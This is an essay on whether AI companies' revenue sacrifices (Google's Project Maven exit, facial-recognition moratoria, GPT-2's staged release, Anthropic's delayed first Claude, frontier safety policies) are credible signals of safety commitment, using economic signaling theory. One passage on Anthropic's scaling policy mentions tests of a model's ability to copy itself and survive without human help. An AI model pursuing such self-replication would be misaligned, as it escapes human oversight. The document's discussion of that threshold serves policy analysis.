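# When AI companies give up revenue for safety or national security, and whether it shows they mean it

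## When a financial sacrifice tells outsiders something

AI companies sometimes give up revenue, citing safety or national security. Since 2018, developers have held back finished models, cut off customers in a rival country, refused a government's contract terms and delayed training new systems, and they have said that they accepted a financial loss in doing so. Most of the large recent cases involve Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, though other developers have made such decisions too. Admirers see these decisions as proof of good faith, while skeptics see them as marketing or as a flattering description of what the company would have done anyway.

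The dispute is hard to settle because outsiders cannot see a company's motives, and the company's own statements about them are weak evidence. Any developer has reason to say it would sacrifice profit for safety, whether or not it would, and can say so without giving anything up. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, concludes that declarations of ethical commitment cannot by themselves serve as signals of ethical intent. They become informative only if the companies that make them also reliably act on them. How informative a signal is therefore depends largely on what Rosenstock calls fakeability, which is how easily a company can send the signal without doing what it stands for.

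The industry's best-known promises were easy to make in this sense. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, covering product safety, system security and public trust. The companies said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) recounts that the first round, which seven companies signed in July 2023, applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time. That round therefore did not cover anything the signatories were already selling.

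Outsiders therefore look for actions that cost the company money. Economists and political scientists use the term "costly signal" for an action that reveals something about the actor because an actor with other aims would not find it worth the cost. So observers need to ask whether a company with other aims would have made the same sacrifice, which is easy to forget when the sum is large.

### The cost has to fall unevenly

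In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) models an employer who can see an applicant's education but must set a wage before finding out how productive the applicant is. Suppose half the applicants produce 1 unit of value, the other half produce 2, and education adds nothing to what anyone produces. The money, time and strain that go into each unit of education are equivalent to losing 1 unit of value for the less productive group and half a unit for the more productive group. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least T units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who gets T units of education ends up with 2 − T, which is worse than 1 whenever T is above 1. A more productive applicant who does the same ends up with 2 − T/2, which is better than 1 whenever T is below 2. So for any T between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants study, and the employer can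 correctly tell the two groups apart.

Education sorts the applicants because it costs the productive ones less, which Spence calls a critical assumption. If it cost everyone the same, they would all make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing however expensive the schooling was. Spence also describes a market in which everyone pays for a diploma. The employer in that market treats applicants without one as certainly unproductive and those with one as average. An average applicant is worth 1.5, so a diploma raises the wage from 1 to 1.5, and if it costs less than 0.5, everyone gets one. Each applicant's choice to pay is sensible, but the employer learns nothing from the diploma.

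A footnote in the same article matters a good deal for companies. In it, Spence adds other returns that education may bring, such as enjoyment or status, to the wage when working out who will study. If these returns are high enough, everybody gets the education and employers can no longer use it to tell applicants apart.

Economists later extended the model from workers to firms. The Nobel Prize organization's page *A. Michael Spence* mentions dividends, which a company may pay to show investors that it is profitable. But giving up cash may also show that a firm has plenty of it, and Spence notes that a signal can be easier to send for people with one good quality without being easier for people with another. A rich AI developer can forgo $500 million more easily than a struggling one, so outsiders may be learning about its finances rather than its motives.

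An invented example with two AI laboratories shows that the size of a loss proves little. Each lab has a new model ready to sell. Delaying it for safety work would lose either lab $500 million in sales, but being believed careful is worth $300 million to either, through customers, recruits and easier dealings with regulators. The careful lab also values the harm avoided at $300 million, while the indifferent lab places no value on it. The careful lab would therefore gain $100 million from a delay (300 + 300 − 500), so it delays. The indifferent lab would lose $200 million (300 − 500), so it releases. Anyone who sees a delay can conclude that the lab is careful.

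If a computing shortage left neither lab with enough chips to serve all the customers it would have won, a delay would lose only $250 million in sales. Alternatively, publicity could raise the value of being believed careful to $600 million, with lost sales unchanged.

| Situation | Sales lost by delaying | Value of being believed careful | Careful lab's gain from delaying | Indifferent lab's gain from delaying |
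|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $500m | $300m | $100m | −$200m |
| Computing shortage | $250m | $300m | $350m | $50m |
| More publicity | $500m | $600m | $400m | $100m |

In both altered situations, both labs delay, so outsiders can no longer tell them apart. The delay loses $500 million in sales in both the starting case and the publicity case, but outsiders can learn from it which lab is careful only in the starting case. A much smaller loss can also separate the labs. If being believed careful is worth only $10 million, a $20 million loss can be enough, provided the careful lab cares enough about the harm to accept the other $10 million in losses.

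These sums assume that outsiders keep rewarding a delay in full after both labs have started delaying, but outsiders who caught on would discount it. Suppose that half of all labs are careful, that a lab which releases on time gets no credit for care, and that the reward rises in proportion to outsiders' confidence. In the shortage, a delay by both labs would then earn each only $150 million. That is less than the indifferent lab's $250 million in lost sales, so it would stop delaying. Once it stopped, a delay would earn the full $300 million again, and the lab would have reason to resume. Delaying and releasing on time are equally profitable for the indifferent lab when it delays one time in five. An outsider who sees a delay should then be five-sixths confident that the lab is careful, up from a half. The same fractions hold in the publicity case. A delay is still some evidence of care,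 though much weaker than before. If the shortage cut the lost sales below $150 million, even the discounted reward would cover them, both labs would delay every time, and a delay would no longer be evidence of care.

The careful lab in the example might value avoiding the harm because it cares about the people who would suffer, or because its lawyers expect lawsuits. It would pass the test either way, so an outsider can't tell its motive from a single delay.

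### Giving up the freedom to change course

Spence had in mind people who rarely enter a market and have no reputation in it to protect. AI developers are few, and the same observers watch them release model after model. Actors in that position can also make themselves believed by binding themselves, a method the economist Thomas Schelling had described before Spence.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a man who values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves nothing. But he can make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price, together with the forfeit, would then cost him more than the house is worth to him. His claim is now true, and he can show the seller the bet to prove it. He has strengthened his bargaining position by making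 it too expensive for himself to pay more.

Schelling set out conditions for when this works, and most of them apply to a company's safety promises with little change. Someone who pledges a reputation needs an audience that can see both the promise and the outcome. Any loophole that the audience can see weakens the pledge, so the terms should specify visible actions and leave little to judgment. The buyer's bet works only if the third party refuses to let him out of it, which suggests that rules a company writes for itself and can rewrite may be weak commitments. Schelling also notes that people try to escape a promise by reinterpreting it so that they have not broken it. Legally enforceable promises are among the strongest. A corporation that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow or to sign a contract, so Schelling counts the "right" to be sued as the power to make a promise.

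Four decades later, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways that governments make their intentions believable, tying hands and sinking costs (*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, 1997). A leader ties hands by making a public promise or threat that will bring a penalty if broken, usually from voters at home. A leader sinks costs by spending money at the outset that can't be recovered, for instance to mobilize troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands. But tying hands also raises the risk of war, because a leader who has promised to fight may have to do so.

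Later work has made tying hands look less dependable. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the penalty for backing down is small, a government with no intention of fighting makes the same threat as a resolute one, then retreats when someone calls its bluff. The paper also reviews evidence from real politics. Many studies find signs that audiences punish leaders who back down, but there is thinner evidence that the punishment is usually large enough to hold them to their threats. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) goes further and argues that states avoid tying their hands at all. They prefer flexible commitments because a binding one could drag them into the wrong war.

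A company's equivalent of the wrong war is a rule that holds it back while less careful rivals go ahead. If Reiter is right about governments, outsiders should expect companies' safety promises to contain escape clauses, and should read those clauses as closely as the promises. A company that breaks its word probably also faces smaller penalties than a government does. It may lose some employees and goodwill, and whether that outweighs the profit from a leading model is an open question in each case.

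### Four kinds of price

Fearon's two methods differ in when the signaler pays and whether payment depends on later conduct. Sinking costs means paying now regardless of what happens later, while tying hands means paying later, and only after breaking the promise. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that these two properties can combine in four ways, and adds the other two. An installment cost falls due over time for as long as the conduct lasts. A reducible cost comes at the outset, but the payer can later recover it by following through.

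Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, brought the four mechanisms to AI. CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Its example of tying hands is a public commitment to test and evaluate models. For sunk costs it suggests large investments in testing facilities, and for installment costs the continuing work of verifying AI systems or accounting for the chips in data centers. Its reducible costs include investment in models whose workings people can interpret. One of its case studies covers how companies release language models, including Anthropic's delay of the first Claude. Applied to a developer deciding what to sell and to whom, the four come out roughly like this:

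| Mechanism | When the price falls due | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example from an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a company that breaks its promise pays | Publishing a frontier safety policy: rules on which safeguards the company needs before it trains or releases more capable models |
| Sunk cost | At the outset | No | Building a testing facility that has no other use |
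| Installment cost | Over time | No, as long as the company keeps going | Turning away a class of customers month after month |
| Reducible cost | At the outset | Yes, a company that follows through recovers some of it | Paying early for safeguards that later let it sell to cautious customers |

CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action that brings the sender a loss if it backs down. This definition fits tying hands well but sunk costs poorly, because a company that has sunk a cost has lost the money whether or not it backs down. The broader definition, under which an actor with other aims would not find the loss worthwhile, covers all four types of signal.

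Real decisions usually combine these kinds of signal. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public and give it to selected technology partners. The sales Anthropic missed in the first weeks were a sunk cost, since it could not recover them whatever it did next. Each further week of holding back would have added an installment cost. Anthropic also tied its hands mildly by publishing its reasons in a 244-page document on the model, which critics could quote if it later reversed course without good cause.

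Installment costs are hard to interpret as evidence because the payer can usually stop paying. Quek observes that an outsider who sees the first payment has to guess at the rest, and that the payer may need to tie its hands somehow to make future payments believable. Reducible costs need care for a different reason. In Quek's scheme, the payment supports the promise because the payer gets the money back only by keeping the promise. If a company will recover its lost sales whatever it does, for example because customers wait a month and then buy, the delay simply cost less than it appeared to.

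Quek also tested how people react to the four kinds of signal. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read online about a Country X that threatened war over a piece of territory. The signal had cost X nothing, a little (2 on a scale of 10) or a great deal (10), and respondents rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at no cost, 2.99 at low cost and 4.27 at high cost, though the dip at low cost could have been chance. Tied hands showed the same pattern, at 4.45, 4.18 and 4.91. With installment costs, even the high-cost rating of 4.35 was not clearly higher than the no-cost rating of 4.00. Only reducible costs raised the rating at each step, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

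These respondents were judging imaginary countries, so the figures are weak evidence of how anyone judges Anthropic or OpenAI. The pattern is still suggestive. Token sacrifices mostly persuaded people no better than no sacrifice, and people seem to have discounted future payments. The finding also concerns what people believe, which can differ from what the evidence supports. In an earlier set of experiments that Quek summarizes, players whom the experimenter had assigned strong resolve sank costs more often, so the signal was informative, but the players who received it backed down just as often when there was no signal.

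### One act is not a promise

Outsiders can learn something from a costly act about a company's aims at the time it acted. A commitment, by contrast, is a promise about future conduct that is costly to break. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines it in nearly those terms and calls a commitment credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. Martin (2010) writes in *International Institutions* that scholars of international relations often confused signaling with commitment until Fearon separated them. People writing about AI companies could easily make the same mistake. Delaying one model doesn't commit a developer to delaying the next, and a developer that has only promised a delay hasn't given anything up yet.

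A single act also becomes weaker evidence over time. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they identify two difficulties that companies share. The first, type shift, is that an actor's aims can change because new people take charge or the same people change their minds, whereas signaling models usually assume that aims stay fixed. The second, power shift, is that a sacrifice that looks large today may be trivial beside what the actor stands to gain once it has much more capable AI. An actor with bad intentions could therefore behave well now, gain trust and wait. These difficulties apply even to a company without bad intentions. It may acquire new shareholders, new debts or a new chief executive, and the revenue it gives up through restraint may grow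 tenfold even if its founders' convictions don't change.

If a company fixes a rule in advance, its actions can be informative even when they sacrifice little. Sawada and colleagues show that a government can signal its resolve through such actions if it commits to a rule linking its resolve to visible actions before it knows how resolute it will be. Observers only need to be able to tell the actions apart, because the rule establishes what each one means. By analogy, if a developer published a rule specifying which test results would make it delay a model, a delay under that rule would be informative about the results even if it cost very little. This works only if the company could not have changed the rule, or its reading of the tests, without anyone noticing.

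### Who is watching

A company that gives up revenue has several audiences, and they want different things from it. Rosenstock lists workers, competitors, consumers and regulators. Some customers will pay more for a supplier they think is careful, while others will notice that it is willing to cut people off. People who worry about AI may join the company or stay. Regulators may ease off, or they may decide that a technology its own makers hesitate to sell needs stricter laws. Rivals may copy the restraint or take the business the company turned down. Anything the company gains from one of these groups offsets the revenue it gave up, even when a different group is judging its motives.

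A company has the least control over how foreign governments interpret its decisions. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google's DeepMind laboratory as an extension of American state power after its AlphaGo program beat the best human players at the board game Go. A government that thinks this way may mistake a company's own decision for official policy. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that some signals are unintended and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments.

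### Four questions to ask of each case

The theory gives an outsider four things to find out about any company that says it gave up money for safety or national security.

1. What was the net cost? This is the revenue and lead that the company gave up, minus what the same act brought in through reputation, staff, customers or saved expense. A company has every reason to quote the gross figure, and often only the company knows the rest.

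2. Would a company indifferent to safety have done the same? A shortage of chips, a legal risk or a wave of good publicity can make restraint profitable for anyone. Where a rival with no such scruples took the same step, or would plainly have done so, the step is poor evidence of care.

3. Was it voluntary? A company that obeys an order shows that it obeys orders. Requests from officials are harder to classify, because the official may hold power over the company's contracts or licenses. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models in mid-2026, reportedly at the US government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

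4. Could the company undo it cheaply? A delay can end with a press release, and a company can edit a policy that it wrote itself. Customers who have moved to a competitor may not come back, and a contract gives the other side the right to sue.

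## 2018 to 2023: the first refusals to sell or release

### Google leaves Project Maven

Google made the earliest of these decisions in 2018, over a contract that was small for a company of its size. It was supplying image-recognition software to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. After Gizmodo revealed Google's role that March, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to pull out, and about a dozen resigned. On June 1, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would finish the contract but not renew it in 2019.

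Greene had told employees that the deal was worth $9 million, but according to leaked emails reported by The Intercept and Gizmodo, Google's share was $15 million over the first 18 months, and spending was expected to grow to $250 million a year. Even $250 million is under 0.2% of the roughly $137 billion 2018 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The contract may have been worth more as a way to get larger military work.

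Staying in Maven would also have hurt Google, which was competing for a small pool of AI researchers and losing some of its staff over the project. According to Gizmodo, Greene told employees that the backlash had been terrible for the company. A firm that cared only about profit could well have dropped a $15 million contract to stop losing engineers, so the exit is better evidence of the employees' bargaining power than of the executives' principles.

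A week later Google published AI principles that listed work it would not do, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. This was closer to a commitment, because Google made the promise in public and its employees had just shown that they might punish a breach. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. The second reason weakens the first, because a bidder unlikely to win gives up little by withdrawing.

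Neither position lasted. The Pentagon canceled JEDI in 2021, and in December 2022 Google became one of four companies sharing the replacement contract, worth up to $9 billion. On February 4, 2025, almost seven years after making the pledge, Google deleted its list of work it would not do, which included weapons and surveillance. Senior Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Maven went ahead without Google, and by 2025 the data-analysis company Palantir had a contract for Maven software worth up to about $1.3 billion.

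### Facial recognition

Google's other refusal of 2018 has held up better. That December it said its cloud business would not offer general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. Customers could use Google's software to find a face in a picture but not to learn whose it was. In 2019 Google made an exception for celebrities, in a tool for approved media companies. Amazon was already selling face matching, so Google was leaving business to a direct competitor. The amount is unknown because Google had no such product on sale.

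Three other companies restricted their facial recognition within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM told Congress on June 8 that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image-analysis service. On June 11, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company did not sell facial recognition to US police departments and would not do so until a national law governed it.

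| Company | Known business at stake | What became of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | No significant revenue, according to a person who spoke to CNBC | In 2023 IBM won a £54.7 million contract for a British government biometrics system that includes face matching |
| Amazon | Apparently small: one Oregon sheriff's office paid about $7 a month | Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely in 2021 |
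| Microsoft | No sales to US police departments, by its own account | Still in force in 2024, when Microsoft added a similar ban to its Azure OpenAI service |

IBM said the British contract was consistent with its 2020 promise because the system was not general-purpose and did not support mass surveillance. Schelling's warning about people who reinterpret a promise to escape it applies here, since IBM could define "general-purpose" for itself. Amazon's 2020 wording also did not specify whether federal agencies counted as police, and in early 2024 a US government inventory listed an FBI project using Rekognition. Amazon replied that the moratorium covered face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations and was still in effect.

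Of the three, Amazon had the most to lose. It had defended its police sales for two years against civil liberties groups, its own employees and some shareholders. But the sums that became public were tiny compared with Amazon's 2019 revenue of $281 billion, and Andy Jassy, who ran its cloud business, said in early 2020 that he did not think the company knew how many police departments used the service. The public mood changed in June, so Amazon would get more criticism for continuing the sales and more credit for stopping them. Even a company that did not care about the harms would have had good reason to make the same announcement that week.

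Microsoft's better evidence of sincerity came earlier, when it refused an actual customer before the issue drew much public attention. Smith said in April 2019 that the company had turned down a California law enforcement agency that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras, because the software made more mistakes with women and minorities. But emails that the American Civil Liberties Union published in June 2020 show that Microsoft tried to sell the technology to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration between 2017 and 2019.

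Congress never passed the law that Microsoft said it was waiting for. Police departments could still buy facial recognition from specialists such as Clearview AI, which had no similar restrictions. The restrictions that lasted were therefore ones that cost companies little to keep.

### GPT-2: holding back a model with no product behind it

OpenAI was a nonprofit research laboratory with nothing to sell when it announced GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text a user types, on February 14, 2019. 凤凰网's *阿莫迪* (2026), a Chinese profile of the former OpenAI researcher Dario Amodei, describes the example that caught the press's attention. Researchers wrote two sentences about unicorns in the Andes, and the model turned them into a news story with a named biologist and invented quotations. This was impressive for the time, but the model often repeated itself or lost track of its subject,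 and in one case it wrote about a fire burning underwater.

The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI published only the smallest version, with 124 million, and withheld the training data and training code. It said people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or produce abuse and spam in bulk. It released the larger versions in stages, publishing one with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on November 5. It also gave some outside researchers early access to the larger versions.

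Many machine learning researchers thought this was a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed reporters beforehand, and *Wired* ran a headline the same day about a text generator too dangerous to make public. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. OpenAI's staff answered that they wanted the field to discuss publication rules before more dangerous models arrived. If so, attention was part of the purpose, and seeking it is weak evidence about whether the worry was genuine. OpenAI had also said before the launch, in its April 2018 charter, that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published.

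The delay produced some evidence about the danger. In August OpenAI reported that it had found people discussing misuse in public forums but no actual misuse, and conceded that skilled, state-backed groups would be harder to spot. In November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version already public. A team at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI's detection program recognized the full model's text about 95% of the time.

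By autumn, OpenAI was protecting very little by withholding the full model. The version already released was nearly as convincing, and in August two recent Brown University graduates had published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. The absence of misuse could mean that OpenAI had exaggerated the threat or that the slow release gave people time to prepare, and nobody ran the comparison that would distinguish between these explanations.

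OpenAI gave up very little by withholding GPT-2. It created a for-profit arm only in March 2019 and launched its first commercial product in June 2020, so it lost no sales. It lost some goodwill among the researchers it needed to recruit, but it got worldwide press coverage and could still use the model itself. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that an enlarged GPT-2 helped persuade Bill Gates in April 2019, when he was the last holdout at Microsoft against investing in the company. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

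OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. (Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model.) Instead, in 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3 on its own computers, saying that this let it cut off abusive users and that it needed the money. Both reasons make sense, but OpenAI's revenue now depended on keeping the weights private, so outsiders could no longer count doing so as restraint. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025.

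### The first Claude

Amodei, who had helped lead the work on GPT-2, left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Within two years the new company faced a similar decision with more at stake. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic also wrote that it tried to be careful about demonstrating new abilities because it did not want to speed up progress in the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Anthropic launched Claude on March 14, 2023.

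CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023) treats the delay as a costly signal that worked. According to the paper, Anthropic gave up possible revenue to show that it would not join the corner-cutting that ChatGPT had set off. The paper classes the loss as an installment cost and says Anthropic's motive was to encourage responsible industry norms rather than to recover the money later through a larger market share.

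The same case study describes a less effective signal from OpenAI. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI published a "system card", a document describing the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Researchers liked the card, but CSET judged that ChatGPT's release four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had regarded ChatGPT as a modest research preview built on a model that customers were already using, which is presumably why it published no such testing for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success still alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to get AI products through its internal reviews faster.

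CSET's reading of Anthropic is weakest on motive. CSET could observe that Anthropic waited, but it had to rely largely on what the company said about why. The size of the loss is also uncertain. Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that the decision was "very commercially expensive" and had lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). That is plausible in hindsight, since ChatGPT had more than 30 million users within two months.

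The strength of a signal depends on what the sender expected to lose, though, and in mid-2022 hardly anyone expected a chatbot to do as well as ChatGPT did. Willison (2025) quotes a *Forbes* interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of ChatGPT that "none of us were that enamored by it". If the people who built it did not foresee its success, Anthropic probably did not think it was giving up such a successful product either. Anthropic had also raised $580 million in April 2022, so it had no urgent need for sales.

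Serving the public would also have been expensive. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a *New York Times* article from early 2023 that *Khaleej Times* reprinted, reports that ChatGPT cost OpenAI a few cents per conversation, probably millions of dollars a week, and often broke down for lack of computing power. Anthropic, a much smaller company, avoided those costs by waiting.

Like Anthropic, Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, that it kept from general use. When employees asked in December 2022 whether the company had missed an opportunity, executives said a chatbot's mistakes could damage Google's reputation. A company could therefore delay a release in the same way out of ordinary commercial caution. Anthropic's delay is somewhat stronger evidence of concern for safety, because a start-up with no search business to protect had less to lose if its chatbot embarrassed it and more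 to gain from the fame of a successful release.

Anthropic has regained some of what it gave up by delaying its release. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that his team had not received the resources it was promised, and Fortune (2024) notes that he went to Anthropic. The delay wasn't the only reason, but a reputation for caution surely helped. The delay has also become part of the company's story. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, introduced it as the $1.5 trillion company that had let ChatGPT go first.

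### Altman's objection

Helen Toner, one of the CSET paper's three authors, was also on OpenAI's board, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was angry about the paper. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*, relays a *New York Times* report on an email Altman sent colleagues after meeting with Toner. He wrote that the paper had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the paper as academic work meant for policymakers, though she later told the board she wished she had worded parts differently.

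Altman then tried to have Toner removed from the board. According to a *New Yorker* account summarized in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, he told some directors, wrongly, that others supported the idea. He reportedly admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. The board dismissed him on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat. Accounts differ on how much the paper contributed to the dismissal. Al-Sibai presents the quarrel as the main catalyst, but people familiar with the board's thinking told *Time* that it was one of several incidents and had not prompted the decision. In court in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, were still describing concerns about Altman's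 truthfulness (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

In these accounts, Altman did not dispute that Anthropic held Claude back, or its reasons for doing so. He objected that the comparison could harm OpenAI. His objection suggests he thought a rival's reputation for restraint was worth something, at least with regulators. Any benefit Anthropic got from that reputation reduces the net cost of the delay.

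### Whether word of Claude hastened ChatGPT

A more serious question is what the delay achieved. Amodei said in 2026 that Anthropic had feared starting an arms race, and that waiting had probably gained the world a few months. But some people who follow AI safety had long suspected that OpenAI knew about Claude and rushed to release ChatGPT because of it.

In June 2026 Reuters reported much the same thing, in an article that Inside Retail republished. OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumors of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as possible. One person recalled being told they had to ship it in two weeks. Reuters attributed the account to four unnamed people familiar with the matter.

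The evidence for a sudden rush is good. The *New York Times* article in Khaleej Times, written within about three months of the events, reports the same mid-November order, the same two-week deadline and the same earlier plan to wait for GPT-4. It cites three people with knowledge of OpenAI, who said some executives feared rivals would release chatbots first. Some of these people may have later talked to Reuters, so the two reports may not be independent.

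The evidence that Anthropic was the rival is weaker. The *Times* article mentions Anthropic only as a start-up seeking money and does not link it to the decision. That link depends on the Reuters report, whose sources recalled the events three and a half years later, when the two companies were racing each other to go public. Reuters does not explain how the rumor reached OpenAI or how accurate it was.

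Other accounts give different reasons for the release. According to the *Forbes* version that Willison quotes, OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in favor of more specialized tools, then revived it when those failed to catch on internally and image generators were drawing wide interest. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told CNBC in an on-the-record interview relayed by OODA Loop that executives had spent a whole meeting debating the release, with Altman in favor of simply trying it. The *Times* adds that they hoped to collect feedback from users. It seems most likely that a rumor about Claude tipped a decision that was already close, but it is much harder to say that ChatGPT would have waited until March without it.

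If the Reuters account is entirely right, the rumor brought ChatGPT forward by about three and a half months, close to the "few months" that Amodei believes the delay gained. Both claims can be true because they compare what happened with different alternatives. The race would probably have begun sooner if Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, and it might have begun later if Anthropic had never built Claude. Critics who blame Anthropic for the race object to its decision to build such models at all, and holding one back does not answer that objection. But the leak is little evidence of whether Anthropic was sincere, since the company made the sacrifice whether or not the delay achieved its purpose.

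The delay also led some people to believe that Anthropic had a lasting policy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly believed the company had committed not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Employees have since described that as a strategic priority at the time, not an explicit commitment, and Anthropic had published no such rule. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and said it outperformed competitors' models on most of the common benchmarks.

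## 2023 to early 2026: promises to stop, and safeguards that turn customers away

Anthropic never published a rule against advancing the frontier, but on September 19, 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which set out when it would stop scaling up its models. It was the first frontier safety policy from any AI company.

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, by how much catastrophic harm they could help cause, and attached safeguards to each level. It based the levels on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks related to copying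 itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build more capable models outpaced its ability to meet the safety procedures.

Anthropic planned to test a model each time the effective computing power behind it rose fourfold. It designed the tests with a safety margin so that they would trigger early. If one triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep the models they already had, so a pause would reduce Anthropic's future growth more than its current sales.

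In Fearon's terms, Anthropic was tying its hands by committing to pause. The company called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of its RSP in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's call for such policies.

By Schelling's standards, the commitment was fairly weak. If a test triggered, Anthropic would decide for itself whether the test had been too cautious, and if it had, the company could write a new one and carry on training. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to help keep it to its mission. No outsider could enforce any of this. But the policy was strict about competition. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the danger of rivals' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" be dangerous too.

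### Exits for when a rival goes first

OpenAI published its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, reports that 11 companies had followed Anthropic's example by early 2026.

All three policies require certain safeguards for certain dangerous abilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development. If OpenAI has not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would require, it is supposed to halt further development. But it also expected to revise the framework before building such a model. A group of senior staff makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can reject.

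Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks. An internal body must approve a documented safety argument before wide release, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, credits the latest version with tighter security but finds that it still relies on the company's own judgment and has little external accountability.

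All three companies also gave themselves ways out.

| Policy | When the company may relax its safeguards | What it promises in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's AI program threatening imminent global catastrophe | To consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | When a rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk to the world | To acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate |
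| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | When other developers do not adopt similar protections | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | When it has rigorously confirmed that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | To say so publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |

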